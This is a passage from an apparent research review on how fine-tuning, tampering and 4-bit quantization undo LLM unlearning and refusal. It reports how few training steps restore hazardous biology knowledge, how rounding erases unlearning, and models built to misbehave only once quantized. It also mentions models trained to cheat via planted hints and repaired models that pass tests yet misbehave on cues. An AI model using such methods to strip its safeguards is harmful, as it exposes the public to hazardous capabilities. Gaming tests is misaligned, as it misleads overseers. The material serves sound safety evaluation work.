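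There is also evidence that this kind of fine-tuning does not produce a single, consistent character. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad data. Among the resulting models that behaved harmfully, some described themselves as misaligned, while others still identified as aligned AI systems.

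Both accounts may be partly right. Vetter and colleagues found that fine-tuning strengthened features for deception and manipulation and suppressed features related to safety and the model's identity as an assistant. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) adds to Zhang and colleagues' evidence that a model can lose refusal and still represent harm. Three models complied with nearly all harmful coding requests after fine-tuning, but a simple classifier could still identify those requests from the models' activations.

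### Refusal lost in one domain spreads to others

Fine-tuning can also damage a single safeguard more widely than intended. A hospital might want a chatbot that discusses medical risks freely but still declines other dangerous requests. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) tried to make this kind of targeted change in Mistral-7B and Qwen-7B by training them to unlearn refusal in one domain. They collected each model's own refusals in that domain and trained the model to make them less probable, without showing it any harmful answers.

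They did this separately for cybersecurity and for "safety", a category of prompts drawn from general tests of harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of prompts refused in four of their seven domains.

| Model and change | Cybersecurity | Safety | Bias | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, original | 67.0 | 94.0 | 96.5 | 100 |
| Cybersecurity refusals removed | 6.0 | 64.0 | 94.5 | 99.0 |
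| Safety refusals removed | 10.0 | 36.6 | 39.5 | 96.5 |
| Qwen-7B, original | 93.0 | 98.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Cybersecurity refusals removed | 10.0 | 91.0 | 94.5 | 100 |
| Safety refusals removed | 13.0 | 18.3 | 62.0 | 71.0 |

Removing cybersecurity refusals had limited effects elsewhere, apart from a 30-point fall in safety refusals in Mistral. Removing safety refusals had much wider effects. In both models, it left the refusal rate lower for cybersecurity than for safety, the targeted category. MMLU accuracy fell by no more than 1.1 points in any of these runs, so general damage to the models is unlikely to explain the lost refusals.

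The models' activations may explain why the spread was uneven. In an early-middle layer of the original Mistral model, the direction for safety prompts overlapped with the activations for every other domain, while the direction for cybersecurity was closest to safety. Refusals tended to fall most in the domains that overlapped most with the target domain. This pattern is only suggestive because it comes from two models and two target domains.

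Adding sample refusals from the other domains to the training limited the damage somewhat. With this addition, Mistral still refused 69.5% of cybersecurity prompts after its safety refusals were removed, slightly more than it had originally, but it refused only 56.5% of bias prompts, down from 96.5%. Qwen's refusal rate recovered to 55% for cybersecurity and 70% for bias.

Mushtaq and colleagues describe the spread of refusal loss across domains as emergent misalignment, but they measured refusal and general ability, not deception or malicious answers. Their results show that refusal in different domains relies on some of the same mechanisms, but not that losing refusal in several domains makes a model less honest.

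### Whether later training suppresses the change for good

Emergent misalignment is easy to reverse at first. Wang and colleagues trained the insecure-code GPT-4o further on secure code, and after 120 examples its misalignment score was 0.1%. The same amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. However, some behaviours in a broader set did not return fully to their original levels even after five times as much training.

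*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether repairing a model with safety training survives further training on insecure code. The researchers first fine-tuned OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on insecure code, after which 29.5% of its answers to the eight questions were misaligned. Fine-tuning on general safety examples cut this to 3.83%. When they trained the repaired model on more insecure code, misalignment rose to 7.21% after 2,000 examples and 14.82% after 18,000, about half its level before the repair.

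A standard reinforcement learning method was more robust, with its rate rising from 3.15% to 6.28% over the same 18,000 examples. The team's own method, PEARL, started at 1.02% and stayed below 2%. PEARL collects misaligned replies from the damaged model, cuts them off at random points, and rewards the model for continuing harmlessly from there. This resembles the recovery training that Qi and colleagues used against shallow refusal.

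Ordinary further training was less of a threat to the repair, and misalignment rates barely changed after the repaired models were trained on 6,000 examples of general reasoning. A firm that fine-tunes a repaired model on harmless data may keep most of the repair, at least for this kind of behaviour. The repair could still hide the problem instead of removing it. Domingues and colleagues cite work in which some interventions produced models that passed the standard tests but misbehaved when the context contained certain cues.

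PEARL was less durable on a second kind of bad behaviour. He et al. trained models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint towards a wrong answer. In gpt-oss-20b, PEARL cut the cheating rate from 70.3% to 2.0%, but training on 2,000 more cheating examples raised it to 21.8%, compared with 35.5% when ordinary fine-tuning had been used instead of PEARL. In Qwen3-4B, ordinary fine-tuning on examples that directly targeted the cheating was more durable than PEARL.

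## Fine-tuning and the return of unlearned knowledge

Further training can restore both bad behaviour that safety training suppressed and knowledge that a developer tried to remove. Researchers had hoped that unlearning would be more robust than refusal, because a model without the knowledge has nothing to reveal when its refusals fail. Li and colleagues had closed models in mind, where the company could run unlearning after any customer fine-tuning and before anyone used the model. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can fine-tune the model after the unlearning.

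### How one method scrambles a topic

The method that Li and colleagues introduced is now usually called RMU, for representation misdirection for unlearning. It trains a few of the model's lower layers to produce the same meaningless activations whenever the text is hazardous. The researchers pick a random direction $u$ before training and keep it fixed. The forget term is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h(t) - c\,u \rVert^2,$$

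where $T$ is the number of tokens in a hazardous passage, $h(t)$ is the model's activations at token $t$, and $c$ sets how large the meaningless vector is. The term reaches zero only if every token produces the same vector, $c\,u$. The later layers then receive identical input whatever the question was about, so they can't work out the answer.

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, found that the unlearned model is very sensitive to particular keywords. Once a prompt triggers this sensitivity, the activations stay distorted for the rest of the text, and the model writes gibberish. This mechanism doesn't require removing the knowledge from the weights, so the knowledge could still be there, masked by the noise that the trigger adds to the later layers.

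### Ten unrelated examples

Łucki and colleagues compared three copies of Zephyr-7B, a now outdated model. The first was a public copy that had undergone RMU. They made the second with negative preference optimization (NPO), which trains the model to be less likely to produce the text it should forget. The third had no unlearning, but they trained it to refuse questions about the hazardous subject, as an example of ordinary safety training.

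Before any attack, all three copies scored only a little above the 25% expected from guessing on WMDP's biology questions. The original model scored 64.4%. The team then fine-tuned each copy on ten examples that contained none of the removed knowledge. They also tried four methods that involve no further training. The table gives percent accuracy on the biology questions.

| | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
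|---|---|---|---|
| Before any attack | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| Erasing directions in the activations | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Pruning a small set of weights | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
| Adding optimised text to the prompt | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Reading answers from intermediate layers | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |

Fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples restored about 92% of the accuracy removed by RMU, 67% of that removed by NPO and 80% of that removed by refusal training. Ten examples on other material cannot teach a model the answers to 1,273 questions on hazardous biology, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights. Li and colleagues had already found that fine-tuning on the whole hazardous dataset undid RMU, but the model could have been relearning the subject from that data. Fine-tuning on unrelated examples would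 not give this knowledge to a model that had never learned it, though a user could still teach it the material.

Unlearned knowledge was hardest to read from the intermediate layers after RMU, but RMU was also the easiest method to undo by fine-tuning. This fits the switch account, since noise hides the answer in those layers, but fine-tuning only has to break the trigger for the noise. The account also explains why the unlearning looked thorough in Li and colleagues' tests, which did not change the weights.

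NPO resisted every other attack better than the refusal-trained copy did, and Łucki and colleagues saw signs of deeper removal in it. But NPO also cut the model's MMLU accuracy from 58.1% to 52.1%, while RMU cut it only to 57.1%, so some of NPO's resistance may come from this general loss of ability. The recovered knowledge was also not always usable. With the optimised text, RMU's model could choose the right options and hold a conversation, but its answers in conversation were often wrong and overconfident.

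### Eight methods and eleven attacks

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight methods to unlearn hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and saved eight versions from each training run at increasing strengths of unlearning. Adding one model published by another team gave them 65 unlearned models.

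The methods treat hazardous text differently. Gradient difference (GradDiff) trains the model to predict it badly, while ELM trains the model to imitate one that doesn't know the subject. Representation rerouting (RR) turns the activations into ones unrelated to the originals, and RepNoise pushes them towards random noise. TAR, the method that also greatly reduced the model's ability in the tests by Hossain and colleagues, simulates tampering during training. PB&J removes certain directions from the activations, and one version of RMU adds adversarial training.

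Che and colleagues attacked every model in eleven ways. Five attacks used only prompts, and the other six tampered with the model. Two of these disturbed its activations, one pruned its weights, one fine-tuned it on ordinary Wikipedia text, and two fine-tuned it on biology papers. The table shows the best version from each method. The first three columns of scores are WMDP biology accuracy. MT-Bench, which grades written answers, shows whether the model can still write fluently.

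| Method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| GradDiff | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| RMU with adversarial training | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| RepNoise | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
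| RR | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| PB&J | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

Unlearning held up fairly well against prompts. The best prompt attack raised RR's score by 0.02 and ELM's by 0.14, and no attack brought a model near its original score of 0.70. Li and colleagues had this setting in mind, although Łucki and colleagues did much better against RMU with an attack designed for it.

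Tampering, however, brought ELM back to 0.71, the same score the original model reached under tampering, and every method that left the model fluent lost more than 30 points of its protection. A single training step on biology papers chosen to be harmless raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Che and colleagues say that all the fine-tuning took 16 steps or fewer, though their appendix lists some runs of 25 and 50, which is still very little training. Quantization, which involves no training, can also undo unlearning.

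TAR is the exception, at 0.36. Its MT-Bench score had fallen from 0.78 to 0.12, however, so it could barely write. Che and colleagues built a score that subtracts this kind of damage:

$$S = \frac{(W - W') - (U - U')}{W - 0.25}.$$

Here $W$ and $W'$ are WMDP accuracy before and after unlearning, and $U$ and $U'$ are general ability, half of which is MT-Bench. A model scores 1 if its accuracy on the hazardous questions falls to chance and it loses no general ability. TAR lowered WMDP accuracy by 0.42 and ability by about 0.38, so it scored $0.04 / 0.45 \approx 0.09$. RR lowered WMDP accuracy by 0.44 and ability by about 0.01, and scored 0.96. A model that can no longer write will also resist attempts to recover its knowledge of biology, at least for a while.

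*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found this pattern more generally. Sixteen of the attacked models regained more than 5 points of accuracy, and unlearning had changed 14 of those substantially without wrecking them. Models that unlearning had hardly changed regained almost nothing because they had lost almost nothing. In the Llama-3.1-8B family, three wrecked models regained at most 1.2 points, so a low recovery score is a good sign only if the model still works.

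### Newer methods

Researchers have since tried to make unlearning harder to reverse, with partial success. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tested NPO, with and without an added defence, on the same Zephyr model. After fine-tuning on 60 hazardous examples, the NPO model answered 63% of WMDP's biology questions correctly, close to the original model's score. With the defence, it answered 36%. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) also reports that models recover less knowledge when unlearned with its method. It compared models at points where they had forgotten equally well, so the gain doesn't come from a different starting score.

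The teams that invented the defences ran these tests, and such results have tended to weaken when outsiders repeat them. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known unlearning methods, only some of which claim to resist relearning. None prevented it once the attackers had tried enough training settings. The attack used hazardous biology text, so it may have taught the model some things afresh. It is therefore better evidence about whether a determined person can restore the capability than about whether unlearning removed it.

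### What three components can explain

Che and colleagues also asked whether the eleven attacks exploit the same weakness. They measured the gain in WMDP accuracy under each attack for 65 models, then used principal component analysis to find a few patterns of gains that, combined in different amounts, approximate all the measurements. Three patterns accounted for 89% of the variation. If the attacks had been unrelated and had varied equally, three patterns would have accounted for only about $3/11$, or 27%. Che and colleagues concluded that different attacks work through related mechanisms.

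The finding is weaker evidence of a common weakness than the 89% suggests. The success of the five prompt attacks was strongly correlated, at between 0.78 and 0.97, so they are almost a single attack. If they were perfectly correlated, and the six kinds of tampering were unrelated to them and to each other, three patterns would still account for $(5 + 1 + 1)/11$, or 64%. The models weren't independent either, since each group of eight came from one training run and nearly all descended from the same run of Llama's own training. A model that has unlearned more also has more to regain under any attack, which by itself could make the gains correlate.

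The details are also evidence against a single weakness. The strongest pattern separated the two kinds of fine-tuning on biology papers from all the other attacks, and the tampering attacks generally correlated only weakly with each other. Che and colleagues suggest that tampering and prompts probe different mechanisms.

Che and colleagues pruned models, a standard way of shrinking them, by setting the least important 15% of the weights to zero. The models that regained the most hazardous knowledge were generally also the ones more vulnerable to prompt attacks. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text showed the same pattern. Results from both methods also predicted the success of a prompt attack run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, whose details most of the team never saw. A developer could therefore use a little pruning as an easy test of whether a model is likely to be vulnerable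 to prompt attacks nobody has written yet.

The table's main limit as evidence about joint failure is that all eleven columns measure the same safeguard, unlearning. Even if very few patterns explain the results, they can't show that unlearning shares a weakness with refusal or truthfulness.

### The same attacks on refusal

Che and colleagues then ran the same types of attack on nine public versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used StrongREJECT to score compliance with harmful requests. Eight had been through refusal training, some of it designed to resist attacks, and one had been trained to comply with everything. Tampering overcame the refusal training in all eight models. Fine-tuning, this time on examples of harmful compliance, did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks on every model except the one that already complied.

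Three patterns accounted for 96% of the variation here, but nine models can differ from their average in at most eight independent ways, so a high figure is easy to reach. Every attack contributed to the main pattern in the same direction, so a model weak against one attack tended to be weak against the others. In the unlearned models, the main pattern instead separated fine-tuning on biology papers from the other attacks. If the same weakness lay behind both safeguards, you might expect the patterns to be more similar, but nine models are too few to support a firm conclusion.

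These experiments come close to testing for joint failure, but they did not measure both safeguards in the same model. All 65 unlearned models came from a chat model that had refusal training, so most of them presumably had both safeguards. Che and colleagues measured only hazardous knowledge in those models and only compliance in the other nine. They also used different fine-tuning data for the two groups. A few steps on biology papers may bring back knowledge of biology and leave refusal intact, or may damage both. They found shared exposure, meaning that small fine-tuning runs can defeat either safeguard in the same family of models. Łucki and colleagues' experiment has the same limit, because their unlearned copies and their refusal-trained copy were different models. Che and colleagues published 64 of the unlearned models, so another team could run StrongREJECT on them before and after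 each attack.

### When unlearning damages refusal

Unlearning changes a model's weights, so it can harm other safeguards even without an attacker. Sweeney tested this in *Revocable Learned State via Process Sidecars* (June 2026). He trained small models on a public skill, then on 64 made-up secret codes tied to project names, and then to refuse questions about those projects. He then removed the codes and checked whether the refusals had survived. A company might face this problem if a customer asked it to delete private data from a model that had received safety training after learning that data.

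He measured refusal by a margin, the log-probability of a refusal minus that of a compliant answer:

$$m = \log p(\text{refuse}) - \log p(\text{comply}).$$

He reported changes in the margin relative to two reference models. A score of 0 means the margin is the same as before the removal, and 1 means it matches a model that had the safety training but never saw the secrets. A negative score means refusal has weakened.

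Gradient ascent, which trains the model to do badly on the text it should forget, made the secrets harder to extract but also reduced refusal. Its average score for refusal was -43.4 over five runs on Qwen2.5-1.5B. The loss was large under all six settings that Sweeney tried on that model, even though each included some training to preserve safety. In a single run on a 9-billion-weight model, the score was -38.7. NPO reduced refusal far less, with an average score of -1.33. RMU barely changed refusal, with a score close to 0, but it left the secrets easy to pick out from decoys. Because RMU didn't unlearn in this test, its score is little evidence of whether unlearning with it is safe for refusal.

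The direction of the change is clear from these scores, but its effect on refusals is hard to judge because that depends on the two reference margins. Suppose the margin was 2 before the removal and 3 in the ideal model. A score of -1.33 would lower it to 0.67, and the model would still favor refusal. A score of -43.4 would lower it to about -41, and the model would almost certainly comply. If the reference margins had been 10 and 10.1, however, a score of -43.4 would leave a margin of 5.7, and the model would still refuse.

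Sweeney's explanation starts from the fact that safety training leaves the model near a low point of its refusal loss. If $d$ is the direction of an unlearning step and $\alpha$ its size, the refusal loss $R$ changes by roughly

$$\Delta R \approx \alpha \, \nabla R \cdot d + \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\, d^{\top} H d.$$

The first term is small because the slope $\nabla R$ is close to zero at the minimum of the loss. The second depends on the curvature $H$. If the loss curves upward in the direction of the step, the step raises the loss, and doubling the step quadruples this damage. Gradient ascent has no stopping point, since a model can always get worse at predicting a text. NPO diverges much more slowly, which may be why it did less harm. The formula holds only for small steps, and Sweeney says that it predicts the direction of the damage but not its size.

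He works for Sideplane AI and was comparing these methods with his own, so an independent test would be welcome. His method starts from subtracting a task vector. He argues that later safety training bends the weight change that stored the memory, so the original task vector no longer matches what needs removing. Correcting for the bend preserved more of the models' refusal behavior than plain subtraction did in all 60 trials, and hid the secrets about equally well. Most of the trials used models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights, which are very small by current standards.

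### Unlearning and truthfulness

Truthfulness can also change during unlearning, and here one study measured both in the same models. RMU usually pushes activations towards a random direction, but a developer can choose a different one. In *Beyond Forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tried a truthfulness direction, which they found by training a classifier on half of the TruthfulQA questions. One version of the method added this direction to the activations on hazardous text, and another erased it. The table gives accuracy for Zephyr-7B in percent, using the stricter of TruthfulQA's two multiple-choice scores.

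| Zephyr-7B | WMDP (biology and cybersecurity) | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.4 | 39.0 | 58.4 |
| Random direction added | 25.6 | 38.4 | 55.9 |
| Truthfulness direction added | 28.2 | 44.9 | 54.9 |
| Truthfulness direction erased | 32.9 | 26.1 | 52.0 |

Truthfulness hardly changed with the usual random direction. Dang and colleagues argue that this is because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any particular direction the model uses. Zephyr-7B has 4,096 activations at each layer, and by their formula, the chance that the cosine between two such directions is below 0.05 is about 99% or higher. Pushing activations along a random direction is therefore unlikely to affect truthfulness.

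Erasing the truthfulness direction removed much of the model's hazardous knowledge and lowered its TruthfulQA score by 12.9 points. Someone who looked only at WMDP would have counted this as a gain in safety. General damage probably explains part of the loss, since MMLU accuracy also fell by 6.4 points. But adding the direction raised TruthfulQA by 5.9 points even though it lowered MMLU by 3.5. On Mistral-7B, adding the direction likewise raised TruthfulQA by 5.9 points, and erasing it lowered the score by 4.1. Dang and colleagues report that they could steer an unlearned model's refusals in the same way, and they warn that this could be a hidden risk if misused.

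## What rounding the weights does to unlearning, refusal, truthfulness and bias

Fine-tuning can bring back unlearned knowledge within a few steps, but someone has to choose the data and run the training. Quantization, which rounds every weight to one of a small set of values, takes a single command. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, notes that the chat models on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit copies of the model the developer tested. People who use these copies trust that the safeguards survived the rounding. Several teams have now tested this, and the results depend on the safeguard, the model and the rounding software.

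### How rounding can undo a small change

Suppose the weights in one part of a model span a range of 0.32. Four bits can represent 16 values, so the steps between them are 0.32/16 = 0.02 wide. Eight bits can represent 256 values, so the steps are 0.00125 wide.

Now suppose unlearning moved each weight by 0.001. Rounding sends a weight to the nearest available value, so the change has an effect only if it carries the weight over the boundary between two steps. If the weights sit at random positions within their steps, the chance of that is the change divided by the step:

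$$P(\text{crosses}) = \frac{\delta}{\Delta}, \qquad \frac{0.001}{0.02} = 5\%, \qquad \frac{0.001}{0.00125} = 80\%.$$

When an unlearned model's weights are rounded to 4 bits, 95% of them take the same value they would have taken without unlearning. The rounded model therefore has nearly the same weights as the rounded original, which can still reproduce the material that unlearning was meant to remove.

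In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) attributed their experimental results to the fact that unlearning, by design, changes weights very little. The retain term penalises drift, and three standard benchmarks for unlearning use learning rates (which set the size of each update) of 0.00001 or less, compared with 0.0003 for the original training of Llama-3-8B.

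In *QUAIL*, Mishra and Mehreen (2026) measured how much unlearning a set of news articles changed the weights of a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights. The weights changed by 0.00003 on average, and 83% did not change at all. When rounded to 4 bits, in steps of about 0.27, more than 99.9% of the weights had the same value before and after unlearning.

However, a weight that does cross a rounding boundary jumps a whole step. In the example, 5% of the weights move by 0.02, so the average change is still 0.001. Rounding concentrates the update in a few large, scattered jumps, and the pattern that unlearning created is lost. The rounding error is typically the step divided by $\sqrt{12}$. This is about 0.006 at 4 bits, six times the unlearning change, and about 0.0004 at 8 bits, well below that change.

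The count of unchanged weights doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Based on Mishra and Mehreen's figures, the 8-bit step would be about 0.017, so only about 0.2% of weights would change value even at 8 bits, yet 8-bit rounding leaves unlearning almost intact. This may be partly because rounding software often sets the step separately for small groups of weights, which makes the real steps finer than a calculation from the full range implies.

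### Forgotten text that came back

Zhang and colleagues took models that other researchers had fine-tuned on either the Harry Potter novels or a set of BBC news articles, had them unlearn that text, and then rounded their weights. The unlearning methods were gradient ascent and NPO, each combined with one of two retain terms. One term keeps training the model on related text that it should remember, and the other holds its predictions on that text steady.

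To test for memorised passages, the researchers gave each model the opening of a passage and scored from 0 to 100 how closely its continuation matched the real one. The table gives the scores for the novels.

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the novels, no unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Gradient ascent, kept training on related text | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
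| Gradient ascent, predictions held steady | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO, kept training on related text | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO, predictions held steady | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
| Never trained on the novels | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |

Rounding to 4 bits slightly damages the original model's memory, so the fair baseline is the rounded original's score of 85.3. After rounding, the model unlearned by gradient ascent with steady predictions recovered 89% of that score. Models unlearned by methods with a retain term kept an average of 21% of the target knowledge at full precision, but had 83% of it after 4-bit rounding.

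Gradient ascent without a retain term kept the novels forgotten at 4 bits, but that model also scored zero on questions about the material it was supposed to keep. The news articles came back to the same degree as with simpler rounding when Zhang and colleagues used AWQ and GPTQ, two widely used 4-bit methods that use sample text to choose the rounded values so that the model's behaviour changes less.

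RMU, the method that scrambles activations on a chosen topic, had damaged the model so badly that it scored zero on questions about the material it should have kept. After 4-bit rounding, that score rose to 41.8, and the score for memorised passages rose from 14.2 to 50.5. Random damage from rounding would not normally repair a model, so the recovery is much easier to explain if rounding discarded most of the changes made by unlearning, including the harmful ones.

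Rounding can also weaken refusal that was added by a small training run. In a test on facts about 200 famous people, one method trained the model to reply that it did not know the answer. The model's score for recalling the facts fell from 76.4 to 25.7, and 4-bit rounding brought it back to 47.3. On questions designed to get around the training, rounding raised the score from 34.2 to 66.9, not far below the original model's 77.7.

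Zhang and colleagues also ran TruthfulQA on the models that had unlearned the novels. Rounding the weights restored a large part of the forgotten text in these models but left their truthfulness about the same. Across six unlearning methods, accuracy changed by between -4.2 and +0.6 points from starting scores of 35% to 37%. However, these models had little trained truthfulness to lose, because they came from a base model and never had the post-training that makes a chat model answer carefully.

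### Methods meant to survive rounding

Rounding can erase small weight changes, so Zhang and colleagues tried making the changes larger with a method called SURE. It raises the learning rate at least fivefold but updates only the parts of the model that matter most for the text to be forgotten. For gradient ascent with steady predictions, SURE lowered the memorised-passage score after 4-bit rounding from 75.6 to 16.4, so the model retained less of that text.

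The larger changes, which protect unlearning against rounding, often reduced truthfulness in these runs. At full precision, SURE lowered TruthfulQA accuracy from 35.7% to 28.6% with one unlearning method and from 35.0% to 30.2% with another, but raised it from 35.5% to 39.5% with a third. For the fourth method, the paper lists a fall from 35.1 to 0.2. The 0.2 may be a fraction, meaning 20%, since random guessing would score far above 0.2%, but even 20% would be a large loss.

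Mishra and Mehreen's method, QUAIL, adds a penalty whenever the unlearned model's raw scores for possible outputs are less than half a rounding step from the original model's on text that it should forget. They report that forgetting survived 4-bit rounding with this penalty, in tests that included the same benchmark of news and novels and a dataset of misinformation from Twitter.

They also argue that the gap guarantees weight changes big enough to cross a rounding boundary, but this doesn't follow, because many tiny weight changes can add up to a large change in a score. The case for QUAIL therefore rests on its experiments.

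Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present *KUDA*, an unlearning method meant to remove knowledge instead of making the model incoherent. It looks for the layers that store the target knowledge and changes only one weight matrix in each. It pushes the model's activations on that material away from their original position, and removes from each update the part that would interfere with what the model should keep. They report near-complete removal, with ability falling by 3.1% on the news and novels benchmark and 1.7% on WMDP.

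Those figures measure removal and remaining ability, not the effect of rounding. Concentrating the update in a few matrices might make each weight change larger, and so more likely to survive rounding, but KUDA would need the same 4-bit test that the older methods failed.

### Refusal in 51 combinations of model and format

Chat models usually learn to refuse through much longer training than an unlearning run, so the small-change argument applies less directly to refusal. An attacker can still use rounding to remove it. Kaya cites work by Egashira and colleagues (2024), who built models that behave harmlessly at full precision and misbehave once a user rounds them. The more common worry is that ordinary rounding will remove refusal unintentionally.

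In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested whether firms can check that a rounded model still gives good answers and assume that it is still safe. The study covered six models with 1 to 7 billion weights, in 51 combinations of model and format. Most were in GGUF, the llama.cpp file format, whose labels run from Q8 (about 8 bits per weight) down to Q2. Eleven used AWQ or GPTQ at 4 bits.

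In nine combinations, refusal fell by at least 10 percentage points while the quality of ordinary answers fell by less than 2 percentage points or improved. Quality is a score for how close an answer is in meaning to a reference answer.

| Model | Format | Answer quality | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | -68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | -61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | -55.5 |
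| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | -0.8 | -22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | -20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | -1.5 | -15.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | -13.6 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | -0.3 | -12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | -12.3 |

A firm that checked only quality would have approved all nine. They include seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ copies, but none of the GGUF copies at 4 bits or more. The most common 4-bit GGUF format, Q4_K_M, changed refusal by at most 2.7 points in any of the six models. The number of bits alone therefore doesn't determine how much refusal a model loses.

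The AWQ and GPTQ results need some caution because rounding should not improve a model's answers, and a gain of 8 points suggests that something else changed too. Kadadekar ran these copies in different software from the GGUF copies, and software can differ in details such as how it formats a prompt. If that contributed, some of the lost refusal would be due to how the model was run. A user who downloads such a copy still gets both effects.

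The models that lost refusal also began their replies in more varied ways, which fits the finding that refusal depends heavily on the first few tokens. Kadadekar built a warning score from features of these openings, and it flagged all nine combinations in the table and one borderline case. However, he tuned the score on the same 45 rounded copies that he tested it on. Examining the models' internals was less useful for detecting the loss, because the refusal direction was almost unchanged in every copy tested (a cosine above 0.97 with the original), including the copies that had stopped refusing.

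This study comes close to a direct test of joint failure. Kadadekar ran TruthfulQA and BBQ, a question-answering test for social stereotypes, on the same 51 combinations. But for each of the nine dangerous combinations, his tables give only the changes in quality and refusal, so readers can't tell from them whether those combinations also became less truthful or more biased.

Kadadekar paired each quality measure with each safety measure, 36 pairings in all. In every pairing, the two measures rose and fell together in some models and moved in opposite directions in others, so neither truthfulness nor bias followed quality consistently. Truthfulness and bias could still fall together with refusal, because two measures can both be unrelated to quality and still be closely related to each other.

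Small changes in truthfulness would also be hard to trust, because two AI graders, Gemma 3 and Claude Sonnet 4, disagreed on 26% of the TruthfulQA answers that both scored, compared with 2% of the BBQ answers. Kadadekar says the study's data package includes the truthfulness and bias results, so another researcher should be able to answer the question without a new experiment.

### Two shifts in opposite directions

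Kaya studied fewer models in more detail. He compared three chat models of 3 to 4 billion weights, each with its own rounded copies, on the same prompts. In one setting, he wrote the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to each of 562 harmful requests and let the model continue. In the other, he gave the model 400 jailbreak prompts and let it write the whole reply. Another AI model judged whether each reply did what the prompt asked.

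The table shows how much the share of compliant replies changed, in percentage points. A positive number means less refusal.

| Model | 8 bits, reply already started | 4 bits, reply already started | 4 bits, free to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.7 | +6.2 | -2.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | -1.2 | 0.0 | -10.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | -1.2 | -1.6 | +3.8 |

Only two of the 4-bit shifts were statistically significant in Kaya's main tests, and they went in opposite directions. Qwen2.5-3B's rate of continuing a harmful reply rose from 18.0% to 24.2%, while Llama-3.2-3B's rate of complying with a jailbreak fell from 45.0% to 34.8%.

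The 8-bit copies are the control. Rounding to 8 bits changed the verdict on 3% to 10% of prompts but left the overall rate the same. Any small disturbance can change an early token and so change whether the model refuses a borderline prompt, in either direction. A safety audit that picked out prompts where the rounded model had stopped refusing would therefore find many even at 8 bits, despite the unchanged overall rate.

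Kaya doubts that Llama's fall in compliance is an improvement. The 4-bit copy also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak (15.2%, up from 9.5%), while it refused plain harmless requests about as often as before. This suggests that the copy reacts more strongly to that style of prompt, not that it is better at recognizing harm. The comparison was exploratory and had not been planned in advance.

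The size of the Qwen2.5-3B shift is uncertain. When Kaya graded a sample of the replies himself, he got +19.4 points, with a 95% interval from 6.0 to 33.4. His result seems to differ from the AI judge's mostly because the judge tended to count replies as harmless if they hit the 128-token limit just as they began to comply. Kaya's grades, the AI judge's and those from a separate safety classifier all show a shift in the same direction.

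### Rounding error compared with random changes of the same size

Rounding a model's weights $W$ to 4 bits adds an error to each weight, so the copy has weights $W + E$, where $E$ is the set of errors. Kaya asked whether these particular errors matter or whether any change of the same size would have the same effect. He built models with $W - E$, which reverses every error, and with $E$ scaled to half or twice its size. He also made three models with the errors shuffled among neighbouring weights and three with random noise of the same size.

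| Change made to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, reply started | Llama-3.2-3B, free to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit rounding | +6.2 | -10.3 |
| Rounding error at half size | +2.7 | -5.8 |
| Rounding error at double size | +10.7 | -17.8 |
| Rounding error reversed | -3.0 | +3.7 |
| Six shuffled or random errors, average | +0.4 | -1.1 |
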